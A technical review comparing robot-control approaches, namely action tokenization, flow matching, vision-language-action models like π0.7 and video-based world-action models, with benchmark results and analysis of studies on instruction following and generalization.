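Pertsch and colleagues compared the two methods by training π0 to output FAST tokens. On the large collection of robot data used for the original π0, the token version matched the flow-matching version's performance with a fifth of the computing time, even on laundry folding. On small datasets of less than 50 hours, the two versions performed similarly. In tests on tabletop tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the token version followed instructions more closely than the flow-matching version, which often failed to follow them. The researchers left the reason for this difference to later work.

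But the token version took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 for flow matching, because it had to generate 30 to 60 tokens one after another, each with a full pass through the language model. The delay did not reduce success on the tasks tested, in which the objects stood still, but it would be a serious problem for a robot that has to keep moving. At 50 hertz, 37 steps go by before a chunk of 50 actions arrives, which leaves only 13 usable actions to cover the 37 steps until the next chunk. No value of s therefore satisfies the condition for real-time chunking. Some researchers try to make the token method faster. *FASTer* (2025), for instance, combines a learned compression method with a model that generates tokens in blocks.

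A common compromise is to train on tokens and act with flow matching. Physical Intelligence used it in *π\*0.6* (2025) and π0.7. The main model learns to predict FAST tokens, while the action expert learns the same movements by flow matching. The expert doesn't receive the tokens as input, and the developers block the expert's training signal from changing the main model. The tokens teach the main model about movement in a format that suits it. The model doesn't generate them while the robot is running, as *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) explains for a model of the same type, so they add no delay. The flow-matching loss can damage what a vision-language model learned from the web, and *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) cites evidence that training on tokens preserves more of it.

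### Whether robots need continuous actions

Yi and colleagues question whether the continuous part is necessary. Earlier comparisons usually changed several things at once, for example by generating tokens one at a time but continuous actions all together. Yi and colleagues trained four versions of one model on the same data. All four used chunks of 24 actions, and the token versions used 512 plain bins per dimension. They were tested on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

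| Version | How it produces a chunk | Success on RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Continuous numbers in one pass | 38.8% |
| Flow matching | Continuous numbers in several steps | 52.7% |
| One-pass bins | All tokens in one pass | 27.1%, or 49.2% with guidance |
| Discrete flow | All tokens, revised in several steps | 53.9% |

Discrete flow starts with random tokens. At every step, the network predicts the whole chunk again from the current tokens, and the program replaces some of those tokens with the new predictions. The 1.2-point gap between discrete flow and flow matching is too small to rank them, since each result comes from a single trained model. But the results show that rounding movements to bins doesn't necessarily lower success.

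The one-pass bins fail differently from regression. The network assigns probabilities to each token separately, and the program takes the most likely one at each position. If "left of the jar" is slightly more likely for the early actions and "right of the jar" for the later ones, the arm starts to the left and then swings across into the jar. Yi and colleagues call this factorization error. Discrete flow made about a fifth as many of these errors, because each prediction depends on the rest of the chunk.

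Guidance also helps. The network makes a second prediction without the observation, and the program raises the probability of tokens that the observation made more likely:

p(k | o)¹⁺ᵝ · p(k)⁻ᵝ

The program rescales the results so they add up to 1. The exponent β sets the strength of the guidance and was 2 in this test. If "left" has a probability of 30% without the observation and 45% with it, guidance raises it to 75%, and the arm goes left even though "right" was more likely before guidance. Yi and colleagues write that one-pass bins consistently outperform regression. On RoboCasa this holds only with guidance, which they didn't apply to regression because regression produces no probabilities to adjust.

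Their results also differ from those of Pertsch and colleagues. With discrete flow, FAST tokens reached only 46.2%, less than plain bins. This is probably because FAST addresses the problem of a model copying earlier tokens when it generates them one after another, which can't happen when it predicts all tokens in parallel. An earlier study that Yi and colleagues review supports this explanation. On LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks, plain bins reached 81.2% when the model generated them one at a time and 94.2% in parallel, almost the same as the 94.9% of a continuous diffusion model.

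Other evidence favors continuous actions. In OpenVLA-OFT, an improved way of fine-tuning OpenVLA, regression reached 95.3% success on LIBERO, compared with 90.2% for bins generated in parallel. Kadam and Parsa report that the complete recipe, which also introduced chunks and parallel generation, raised OpenVLA's success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1% and made it produce actions 26 times as fast. They consider regression well suited to fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks. Demonstrations of a narrow task probably contain fewer alternatives to average, which would explain why regression can do well there despite the averaging problem in the jar example.

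It is also unclear whether flow matching works well because it can represent several good movements. In tests by Yi and colleagues, guidance made the generated movements less varied, yet success rates rose. Finishing the movement the robot has started may matter more than keeping alternatives available.

The role of precision is also disputed. The four versions predicted recorded actions with similar error, and lower error didn't consistently go with greater success. Yi and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof by Cao and Xie that the harm from rounding grows only moderately with the length of a task if the machine is stable and the policy is smooth in a certain sense. If these conditions don't hold, rounding errors may still grow exponentially, as Simchowitz and colleagues warn.

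The most advanced systems still usually use flow matching, according to Kadam and Parsa. Discrete flow could be just as fast, because it also revises a whole chunk of actions at each step. Tests on RoboCasa can't settle this, because its objects don't move while the model computes. In Wen and colleagues' tests with moving targets, the best policy depended on the task and the target's speed.

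## The case for teaching a vision-language model to act

Many developers, including Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence and Alibaba's Qwen-VLA team, attach these methods of producing motion to a vision-language model, for much the same reason. The model has already learned from the web what a colander looks like, what "the shelf below" means and that ice cream belongs in the freezer. Teaching a robot these things by teleoperation would take far too long. With a vision-language model as the starting point, the robot data only has to add movement and connect it to familiar objects and words.

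Suppose a household has 1,000 kinds of object and a robot needs 50 kinds of movement, such as wiping, pouring and hanging up. That makes 50,000 combinations. Recording each one ten times, for a minute each time, would take more than 8,000 hours, nearly as long as all of π0's training data. Many of the combinations make no sense, but homes also differ in layout, lighting and clutter, which multiplies the number again. A model that can already tell a ladle from a whisk needs examples of each movement on only a varied sample of objects. If the approach works, the model can then apply the movement to the rest, which researchers call compositional generalization.

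RT-2 provided early support for the idea. Brohan and colleagues found that the same kind of network performed much worse with new objects and surroundings when they trained it from scratch on robot recordings. It performed best when they mixed web data with the recordings.

### How π0.7 divides the work

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is an example of this design. Ai and colleagues started with Gemma 3 as the backbone. It is an openly available Google VLM with four billion parameters, about 400 million of which encode images. They added an action expert with 860 million parameters, which generates chunks of 50 actions by flow matching.

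The action expert has access to the backbone's internal vectors at every position of the images and text. It therefore doesn't depend on a verbal summary such as "mug on the left", which would leave out the angle of the handle. Each of the 50 actions in a chunk can also influence the other 49, so the actions form a coherent movement. In its smallest configuration, with three camera images, π0.7 computes a chunk in 38 milliseconds on one data-center graphics processor. Adding past images and subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later, raises this to as much as 127 milliseconds.

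### Protecting what the backbone learned

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Unless it is blocked, the gradient of the action expert's loss also reaches the backbone and changes its parameters. A new action expert starts with random parameters, so its first gradients contain little useful information about movement, but they could still disturb the parameters that let the backbone recognize a mug.

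Ai and colleagues prevent this by knowledge insulation. In simplified form, the training loss is

L(θ, φ) = L_tokens(θ) + L_flow(φ, h)

θ stands for the backbone's parameters, φ for the action expert's, and h for the backbone's internal vectors. These vectors depend on θ, but the training program treats them as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient of the second term. The action expert therefore learns to use whatever the backbone computes, while the backbone learns only by predicting tokens. Some of those tokens are FAST tokens, so the backbone still learns about movement.

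Insulation may make delicate work harder to learn. Such work may require a detail that the backbone doesn't need for predicting tokens, such as the exact angle of a contact, and insulation prevents the action expert's errors from training the backbone to represent that detail.

Ai and colleagues took the technique from a 2025 paper by Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, who found that adding an action expert without insulation slowed training and weakened the transfer of web knowledge. Pertsch and colleagues found that π0 followed instructions better when it learned from tokens, which is consistent with this result. But none of π0.7's ablations, experiments that leave out one ingredient at a time, removes the insulation, so how much it contributes to the model's results is unknown.

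The backbone can also lose knowledge while it learns to predict FAST tokens. To counter this, developers use co-training, which means continuing to train the model on other tasks alongside the robot data. For π0.7, these tasks include finding objects in pictures, describing their attributes, answering questions about images, continuing text and captioning videos. If a parameter change improves the prediction of movements but makes the model worse at finding a spoon in a photograph, the loss on the second task rises, and training on that task works against the change.

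### Learning from imperfect recordings

Developers usually select only clean demonstrations for imitation, which wastes much of what they record. Ai and colleagues also kept slow and clumsy demonstrations, failures, and runs by earlier versions of their models. A policy that imitated all of these equally would reproduce the mistakes along with the successes, so they stated in the prompt how well the robot had performed in each recording.

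They call these additions episode metadata:

| Label | How it is set in training | What the developers request in use |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 control steps | A length shorter than about 85% of the recordings of that task |
| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made an error in this part of the recording | No mistake |

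The paper's sample prompt for peeling vegetables gives a speed of 8,000 steps (two minutes and 40 seconds on a 50-hertz robot), a quality of 5, and no mistake. It also includes whether the model should output joint angles or gripper positions.

The effect follows from the rules of probability. If m stands for the metadata, a policy that never receives it learns

p(A | o) = Σₘ p(m | o) · p(A | o, m)

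which mixes all the ways in which people and robots performed the task. If 70% of the recordings in some situation are clumsy, a perfect imitator will be clumsy 70% of the time. A policy trained with the labels learns each p(A | o, m) separately, and the user can ask for the good one. The clumsy recordings are still useful, because they show the model what objects look like from unusual positions and how they respond when a grasp goes wrong.

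During training, the program omits all metadata from 15% of examples so that the model also learns to act without it. This makes guidance possible, as in the token models of Yi and colleagues, but here guidance strengthens the influence of the metadata.

Ai and colleagues tested the metadata labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate versions of the model on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on all of them, each with and without metadata. With metadata, the model kept improving as they added data, even though the average quality of the data fell. Without metadata, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse. On making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, leaving out either the metadata or the recordings of earlier models lowered performance, most clearly in throughput, the number of successful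 completions per hour.

This method still required people to score recordings and mark the mistakes. However, scoring a recording takes much less effort than giving a new demonstration, and it turns a failed attempt into usable data.

### Unfamiliar rooms and unusual requests

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. They set up 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects, opening furniture or cleaning up a spill. The rooms were messy, so the robot could have done many other things instead. π0.7 followed a much higher percentage of instructions correctly than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6.

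The researchers also varied the wording. All three models could follow the instruction "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was considerably better than the other two when asked for an object used to eat soup, or for the fruit on the largest plate. To fulfil the soup request, a model needs to connect soup with spoons rather than match a familiar phrase to a familiar movement. Web pretraining should supply that sort of knowledge.

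The hardest tests required the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In the training recordings of clearing a table, robots always put rubbish in the trash and dishes in a separate bin. Ai and colleagues instead asked the robot to throw away seven dishes and utensils and put five pieces of rubbish in the dish bin. In another test, the robot had to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, after training only on the opposite direction. π0.7 substantially outperformed the earlier models on both tasks, but it needed generated subgoal images to succeed on the microwave task.

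This result complicates the case for VLMs. The subgoal images come from a separate 14-billion-parameter model, almost three times the size of π0.7, which learned to generate and edit images from web data. Some of the web knowledge behind π0.7's best results therefore comes through these images. The comparisons with π0.5 and π0.6 also don't isolate the value of starting from a VLM, because those models started from one too. They mainly support the newer training recipe, including its more varied data.

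There is better evidence that variety in the training data helps. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of robot data that covered the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. The version without the most diverse data did much worse on short tasks for which the researchers had collected no data, such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan.

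π0.7 could not complete longer unfamiliar tasks, which took up to five minutes, from a single request, but a person could talk it through them. To have it cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, for example, the person told it to open the fryer, then to pick up the potato, and so on. Physical Intelligence had no robot recordings of this task, though similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. The researchers then used the spoken steps to train a second model to give the instructions. Over five tasks, the robot performed about as well with this model as it had with a person, and nobody had to steer its arms to teach it. Supporters of VLAs see the ability to teach a robot by talking to it as a major advantage of building on language.

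Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, and often more than 90% for tasks in the training data. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are really unfamiliar, because a dataset this large may contain a similar movement under another name or as an incidental part of another task. They argue that compositional generalization means recombining such pieces, and that a user benefits either way. That is reasonable for someone who wants a working robot, but the possible overlap makes the tests less informative about tasks whose pieces are missing from the training data.

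### Moving a skill to another robot

Developers also hope that a large shared model will transfer skills between robots with different bodies. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could apply motions learned on one robot to another without a version of the model specialized for each.

Ai and colleagues tested how far this transfer goes. When the data for setting a table came from several kinds of robot, π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all performed well on a two-armed robot. When the data for putting a pouch in a backpack came only from a large pair of UR5e industrial arms, and a smaller robot had to do the task, π0.5 failed badly but the newer two still did well. π0.7 had its clearest lead when the task of putting shirts in a paper bag was transferred from two small arms to one large one. The operators had used one small arm to hold the bag open and the other to insert the shirt.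 π0.7 used the longer reach of the single UR5e to lower the shirt into the bag from above.

In the best-known test, π0.7 folded a T-shirt with two UR5e arms. It had learned other tasks on these arms, but all its folding data came from other robots, mostly lighter ones. The UR5e arms are also longer, and they stand at the sides of the table. Operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper and pressed the cloth against the table before lifting it, but π0.7 gripped the cloth vertically with the UR5e, which suits the position of those arms better.

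For comparison, the researchers recruited ten people from the most experienced 2% of their operators, with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation. All of them had worked with the smaller robot, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practice, starting from a shirt laid flat on the table.

| | Operators | π0.7 with subgoal images |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the task | 90.9% | 85.6% |
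| Complete success | 80.6% | 80% |

Complete success required three folds, aligned to within five inches, and the highest score for neatness. The result is good evidence of transfer, since a policy that merely replayed joint angles from the small robot would have failed. It doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a skilled operator, because people would probably improve after a few tries on the new arms. With only 30 human attempts, the operators' underlying success rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. This kind of transfer could let developers record delicate work on cheap, light arms and use it on industrial arms that are awkward to steer.

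Google DeepMind's smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, needs some data from each new robot body. Parada reports that it adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even when the robot has a very different shape and different sensors.

### Hands and whole bodies

Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, extended the VLA approach to a full humanoid. Earlier Gemini models controlled only the upper body for work at a table. In a demonstration that Parada describes, the Apollo 2 robot put away a watering can by carrying it from a table to some shelves and setting it in the right bin on the lowest one. The model can also control a five-fingered hand well enough to tie knots or seal a plastic bag.

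It does not do these things reliably. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* lists success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 44% for tying a trash bag and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag. *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde* (Lellouche, 2026) gives a rate of 45.7% for picking an object up from the floor. Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, said that robots still learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

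Google DeepMind then tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success rate are relative, so a 40% rate would rise to between 52% and 80%. Some tasks improved more, such as closing a toolbox lid, where 智东西 reports that the success rate rose from zero to 93%. The approach is still improving quickly, but these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the VLM rather than from better robot data.

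A VLA described as having "whole-body control" may not command every joint directly. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid that runs on Gemini Robotics On-Device. The VLA sets target angles for the arm and hand joints, but for the legs it sets only a walking velocity and a direction to face. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), turns these targets into commands for all the joints and keeps the robot balanced. The VLA plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and processes new images only after the robot has carried out the plan, which would be far too slow to catch a stumble. Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 may divide the work differently. On its product page for 2.5, Google DeepMind says the model dynamically balances the robot's center of gravity while the robot steps, squats and bends.

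### When the robot ignores the instruction

A VLM's knowledge is of little use if it doesn't affect what the robot does. In October, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Encoded but Not in Control* by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. For example, if a policy had learned to pick up the tomato sauce in a certain scene, they asked for another object that was visible and within reach. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

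| Setting | Model | Reached for the requested object | Reached for the usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robots | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robots | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this problem. In the same simulated scenes, π0.5 succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original instructions. When Jiang and colleagues replaced each instruction with an unrelated random sentence, it still completed the original task 64.9% of the time.

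The training data may explain this simply. If a scene always appears with the same instruction, then p(A | image, instruction) equals p(A | image) throughout the data. A policy that ignores the instruction can then achieve the same training loss as one that follows it, so imitation doesn't favor following it. Policies should ignore the instruction less when one scene appears with many tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share a scene but have different goals, replacing the instructions with random sentences cut π0.5's success from 98.0% to 11.7%. The policies can evidently use language when they can't infer the task from the image.

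Jiang and colleagues also looked inside the two VLAs. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, to identify the requested object from the vectors for the instruction. The probes were almost always right, so the information was present, but the robot usually reached for something else. The researchers also measured how much each kind of input contributes to the action expert. The instruction's share was about 26–28% in π0.5 on the LIBERO tasks and 9.7% on real robots. In one case, they changed the request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, and the vectors for the new words still drew most heavily on the part of the image with the tomato sauce.

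### Whether fine-tuning erodes the backbone's knowledge

The same study is relevant to a broader worry that training a VLM to control a robot destroys the knowledge it was chosen for. Jiang and colleagues compared the instruction vectors in π0.5 before and after they fine-tuned it. Before fine-tuning, instructions naming the same object had similar vectors across scenes. Afterward, in the middle layers, vectors from the same scene were similar whichever object the instruction named.

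To measure the shift, they split the vectors into 12 components and calculated how much of the variation in each one the scene explained beyond what the object explained:

U_scene = R²(scene and object) − R²(object)

R² is the share of the variation that a statistical model explains. If scene and object together explain 90% of a component and the object alone explains 30%, the scene's own contribution is 60 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues calculated the object's own contribution in the same way. In every layer they analyzed from the second onward, the scene's contribution rose and the object's fell in all 12 components. Fine-tuning had made knowledge of the object less prominent but had not erased it, since the probes could still identify the object. The researchers don't claim that the shift caused the failures.

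A defender of VLAs can reply that this result reflects narrow fine-tuning. The base version of π0.5 had already learned to control robots, and its vectors were still organized mainly by object. The shift appeared when the researchers specialized it on a small set of scenes. π0.7 is meant to work without such specialization, and its more varied data, knowledge insulation and co-training should help preserve the connection between words and actions. Its success with the reversed dishes and rubbish supports this reply. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't test π0.7, and Ai and colleagues ran reversed tests on only two tasks, one of which depended on subgoal images.

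Developers who do need to specialize a model have other options, some of which Jiang and colleagues review. One adds training examples that pair the same scene with different instructions and actions, so the policy can no longer infer the task from the image. Another uses guidance to strengthen the difference between the action predicted with the instruction and the action predicted from the image alone. Developers can use either one without giving up the VLM. Replacing it with a video model would not be enough, since FastWAM and LingBot-VA reached for the usual object at least as often as the VLAs in most comparisons.

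## The case for starting from a model that predicts video

Video can show a model how a knot comes undone, which captioned photographs hardly do, though they can teach it what a shoelace looks like. This is the main argument for building robot policies on video generators. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two instructions. RT-2 could follow "move coke can to Taylor Swift" because it had learned to recognize the singer from the web and to move objects from robot recordings. But a VLA fails at "untie the shoelace" if its robot recordings don't include that movement. On this view, a vision-language model contributes knowledge of what to do, and the robot data has to supply nearly everything about how to do it.

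A video generator learns by predicting the frames of a clip. To predict how a hand unties a lace, it has to represent how the lace slides and when the knot gives way. The clips don't need motor-command labels, and every frame gives the network something to predict. *ZimaBlue* (Joy Future Academy, 2026) argues that even a crooked grasp or a slipping object is informative, because the model has to account for what happens next. First-person videos of people working with their hands are plentiful, but ordinary VLA training can hardly use them because most contain no commands.

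World-action models use this knowledge by predicting future observations along with actions. Ye and colleagues prefer "world" to "video" in the name because later models may also predict touch or force.

### From predicted frames to movement

Many of these video generators use flow matching, as π0 does, but they turn noise into a short clip instead of actions. An encoder first compresses the frames, so the network has fewer numbers to generate, though still far more than an action chunk contains. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) compares several ways of getting motor commands from such a model.

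The most direct design generates a video of the task and then infers the actions that would produce it. Roboticists call this inference inverse dynamics. Ordinary dynamics predicts the result of an action, while inverse dynamics starts from the result and works back to the action. If the gripper is 10 centimeters to the left of the cup in one frame and 7 centimeters in the next, it must have moved 3 centimeters to the right. With v for the future video, the policy becomes:

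p(A | o) = Σᵥ p(v | o) · p(A | o, v)

The video model supplies the first factor and the inverse dynamics model supplies the second. In practice, the program samples one video instead of summing over all possible videos. Once that video shows the arm passing to the left of a jar, only one route fits, so the program is much less likely to average two routes. The second factor also depends more on the robot's body than on the task, so Ye and colleagues expect learning it to take less robot data than learning every task directly. The weakness is that a wrong video leads to wrong actions.

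Another design generates video and actions together in one network. The two are more likely to match because each can influence the other at every step from noise to finished sample. But this design requires recordings that contain both images and commands, and training for realistic video may conflict with training for precise movement.

One design saves compute by passing a video network's internal vectors to an action expert without finishing the clip. Developers then can't watch the robot's plan. Zhang and colleagues note that it is also hard to tell whether the action expert uses a real forecast or just patterns that correlate with the task.

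It is also possible to predict compact features in place of pixels. Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, convert each camera image into a set of vectors e with an existing image encoder. They train a second network to predict the vectors of the next image, ê, with the loss

L = ‖ê − e‖²

To plan with this network, a program uses it to predict where many sequences of actions would lead, then chooses the one that ends closest to a picture of the goal. LaLa-World planned 13.9 times as fast as a comparable model that generated its predictions from noise, took a sixth as much compute to train, and produced plans that were at least as good.

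### DreamZero, Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA

DreamZero, the Nvidia model that Ye and colleagues describe, starts from an openly available video generator with 14 billion parameters. It generates video and actions together in 1.6-second chunks, each with eight frames and 48 actions. After the robot carries out the actions, the program replaces the predicted frames in the model's context with real camera images, so errors in the predicted video don't build up from one chunk to the next.

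The developers recorded about 500 hours of teleoperation in 22 homes, shops, offices and similar places, with little repetition. They used this data to train DreamZero and two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6. They trained two versions of each VLA, one starting from a plain vision-language model and the other from a model that had already learned from thousands of hours of robot data. They ran all tests in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects.

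| Average progress through the task | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best VLA with earlier robot training | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| VLAs without it | Near zero | Under 1% |

These figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks, and complete success is rarer. In a separate test on a single Franka arm, each model made 40 attempts at tasks whose verbs were missing from the training data. DreamZero completed nine, GR00T N1.6 five and π0.5 three.

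To check whether DreamZero's size explained its lead, the developers also built VLAs with 5 and 14 billion parameters. In a shorter training run, these VLAs scored zero even on simple pick-and-place tasks, while DreamZero reached 21% at the smaller size and 50% at the larger, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. But the zero scores on such simple tasks suggest that the training setup may also have suited the VLAs badly.

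DreamZero could also learn from video without commands. Its progress on nine new tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% after the developers added 12 minutes of video of people doing the tasks, and to 55.4% with 20 minutes of video of another robot. The standard errors are 8 to 10 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Speed was a serious problem because the first version took 5.7 seconds to compute a chunk that lasted 1.6 seconds. The developers divided the work between two processors, reused earlier results and stored numbers less precisely. They also trained a version that produces finished actions in one step while the video is still mostly noise. Together, these changes cut the time to 150 milliseconds, or about seven chunks a second, on two GB200 data-center processors. The one-step version made 74% progress at clearing a table, compared with 83% for the four-step version.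 Ye and colleagues acknowledge that current VLAs can run at over 20 hertz on consumer hardware.

Cosmos Policy adapts Cosmos-Predict2, another Nvidia video model, to predict actions together with future frames. It can also predict several possible futures and score them before acting. *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (Jo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists its success rate on 24 RoboCasa tasks as 67.1%, compared with 62.5% for π0 and 64.1% for GR00T N1.5. Song and colleagues turned LaLa-World into a policy that performed about as well as their adapted version of Cosmos Policy and ran up to 5.5 times as fast.

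LingBot-VA predicts a stretch of video, then the actions that go with it, and repeats this in one long sequence, keeping the earlier part as context. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives its success rate as 92.2% on RoboTwin, a simulated set of more than 50 two-armed tasks, and 98.5% on LIBERO, compared with 79.8% and 96.9% for π0.5. Without pretraining on robot data, LingBot-VA scored 80.6% on RoboTwin, so its lead there may come more from robot data than from the video model. Yuan and colleagues built a model that also predicts video before actions, and it took 810 milliseconds per chunk.

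### Whether the robot has to imagine while it acts

These results don't explain why predicting video helps. Learning to predict video may give the network better internal vectors, or the robot may need the imagined future when it acts. Yuan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by training four versions of one model, all with the same five-billion-parameter video backbone, action expert and robot data.

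| Version | Trained to predict video | Generates video while acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | Together with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Yes | Before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per chunk, less than a quarter of the video-first version's time. Yuan and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from predicting video during training.

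They also tested the models on folding towels with a real robot, using 60 hours of demonstrations. The Fast-WAM variant without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. But π0.5 with its usual pretraining on robot data folded more reliably and faster than every Fast-WAM variant. Without that pretraining, π0.5 did substantially worse than the variants trained on video. A video model therefore seems to be a better starting point when robot data is limited, but a large amount of robot data can outweigh that advantage. The test didn't include a video model with equivalent robot pretraining, so it can't show which starting point is better when both have it.

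*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, September 2026) showed that Fast-WAM's good results depended on familiar test conditions. Its experiments kept the Fast-WAM architecture, data and training budget the same and varied only whether the action expert could access the part of the network that represents future frames.

| Test in simulation | With the future | Without it |
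|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Same tasks with changes to the camera, lighting, wording and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, after video of them without commands | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The last row matters most to the case for video, because learning a task from video alone is one of the main benefits supporters promise. Only the model that used its predictions of the future while acting could do this.

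Zhou and colleagues then tested how clear the predicted future has to be. Their model normally generates video in ten steps. They stopped it after the first, when the positions for future frames still contained pure noise. This single pass provided almost all the benefit, and the other nine steps added at most 1.8 percentage points in any test. But when they replaced the noise with zeros, success on one group of new tasks learned from video fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. A likely reason is that the network learned in pretraining to turn noise into plausible frames, so it starts to predict the future when it receives noise but not when it receives zeros.

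Simple-WAM is trained for this single pass. It takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for full video generation and 62 for Fast-WAM. On a real two-armed robot, with changes to the lighting, layout and background, Simple-WAM succeeded 69.2% of the time, while Fast-WAM succeeded 25.2% of the time.

In November, *iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) reported an even larger gap with DROID, a public collection of 95,000 recordings from 564 scenes. On three real tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, a policy that first generated a future video succeeded 80.0% of the time, while one built like Fast-WAM succeeded 13.3% and often handled the wrong object.

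However, a single pass over random noise succeeded less than 3% of the time in their DROID simulations, because the noise can conflict with the demonstration during training. If a demonstration passes to the left of the jar, but the noise would have turned into a video of the arm passing to the right, the action expert learns to go left from a forecast of the arm going right. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this by calculating which noise would have produced the demonstrated video and using that noise in training. When the robot acts, any random noise works, because there is no demonstration to contradict it. Their model, iWAM, succeeded in 85.0% of the real trials and had about a sixth of the delay of full video generation.

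The difference from Zhou and colleagues' result probably comes from the data. LIBERO's demonstrations are so uniform that a random future is usually close to the demonstrated one. On DROID, the average squared difference between the two was more than ten times as large as on LIBERO. The training also differed. Zhou and colleagues trained the video network and the action expert together, while Kapoor and colleagues trained the video network first and then froze it.

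Jo and colleagues provide evidence that a robot can do without even this single pass over the future. In training, a frozen video model processes both the current image and the real future frames. A second network receives only the current image and learns to match the video model's internal vectors. The resulting policy, DreamFree, succeeded in 32 of 50 real trials, compared with 28 for DreamZero and 8 for π0.5. The lead over DreamZero is too small to mean much. The matching step had a clearer effect, since success on RoboCasa fell from 71.7% to 47.2% without it, close to Fast-WAM's 44.4%.

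A robot's policy therefore needs some kind of forecast in unfamiliar conditions, but the robot doesn't seem to need a finished video. Ordinary video training doesn't reliably put that forecast into the features of the current image. The forecast has to come either from extra computation while the robot acts, which Kapoor and colleagues compare to a language model's reasoning before it answers, or from training designed to put it in those features, as in DreamFree.

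### Cost, wrong predictions and ignored instructions

The most obvious objection to world-action models was the amount of computation they need, and it is now much weaker. DreamFree has a video backbone of 14 billion parameters but runs at 11 hertz on a data-center processor, with only about 10% more delay than π0.5. *ZimaBlue* divides the work between two networks. The larger, with five billion parameters, models the scene at a slower rate. The smaller, with half a billion, combines the larger network's latest internal vectors with new camera images to produce new actions every 33 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

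Errors in the predicted video are a more serious problem. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video, which the robot then followed accurately. In Jo and colleagues' tests, DreamZero failed all five attempts at each of three tasks: covering a strawberry with a towel, hanging a hat on a tripod and putting bolts in a bowl. It often continued an unsuccessful movement after its first mistake.

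Ye and colleagues reply that better video models will therefore make better robots, and the improvement from 5 to 14 billion parameters supports this. Joy Future Academy attributes part of the problem to the animation, special effects and cuts in web video, so it trains on first-person video instead. Zhou and colleagues leave the video unfinished. When they changed the camera position, Simple-WAM succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the version that generated full video, perhaps because an unfamiliar view degrades the generated frames. But in the same test π0.5 reached 78.4% and LingBot-VA 86.4%. Both had been pretrained on large amounts of robot data, which seems to matter more here than the choice between images and video.

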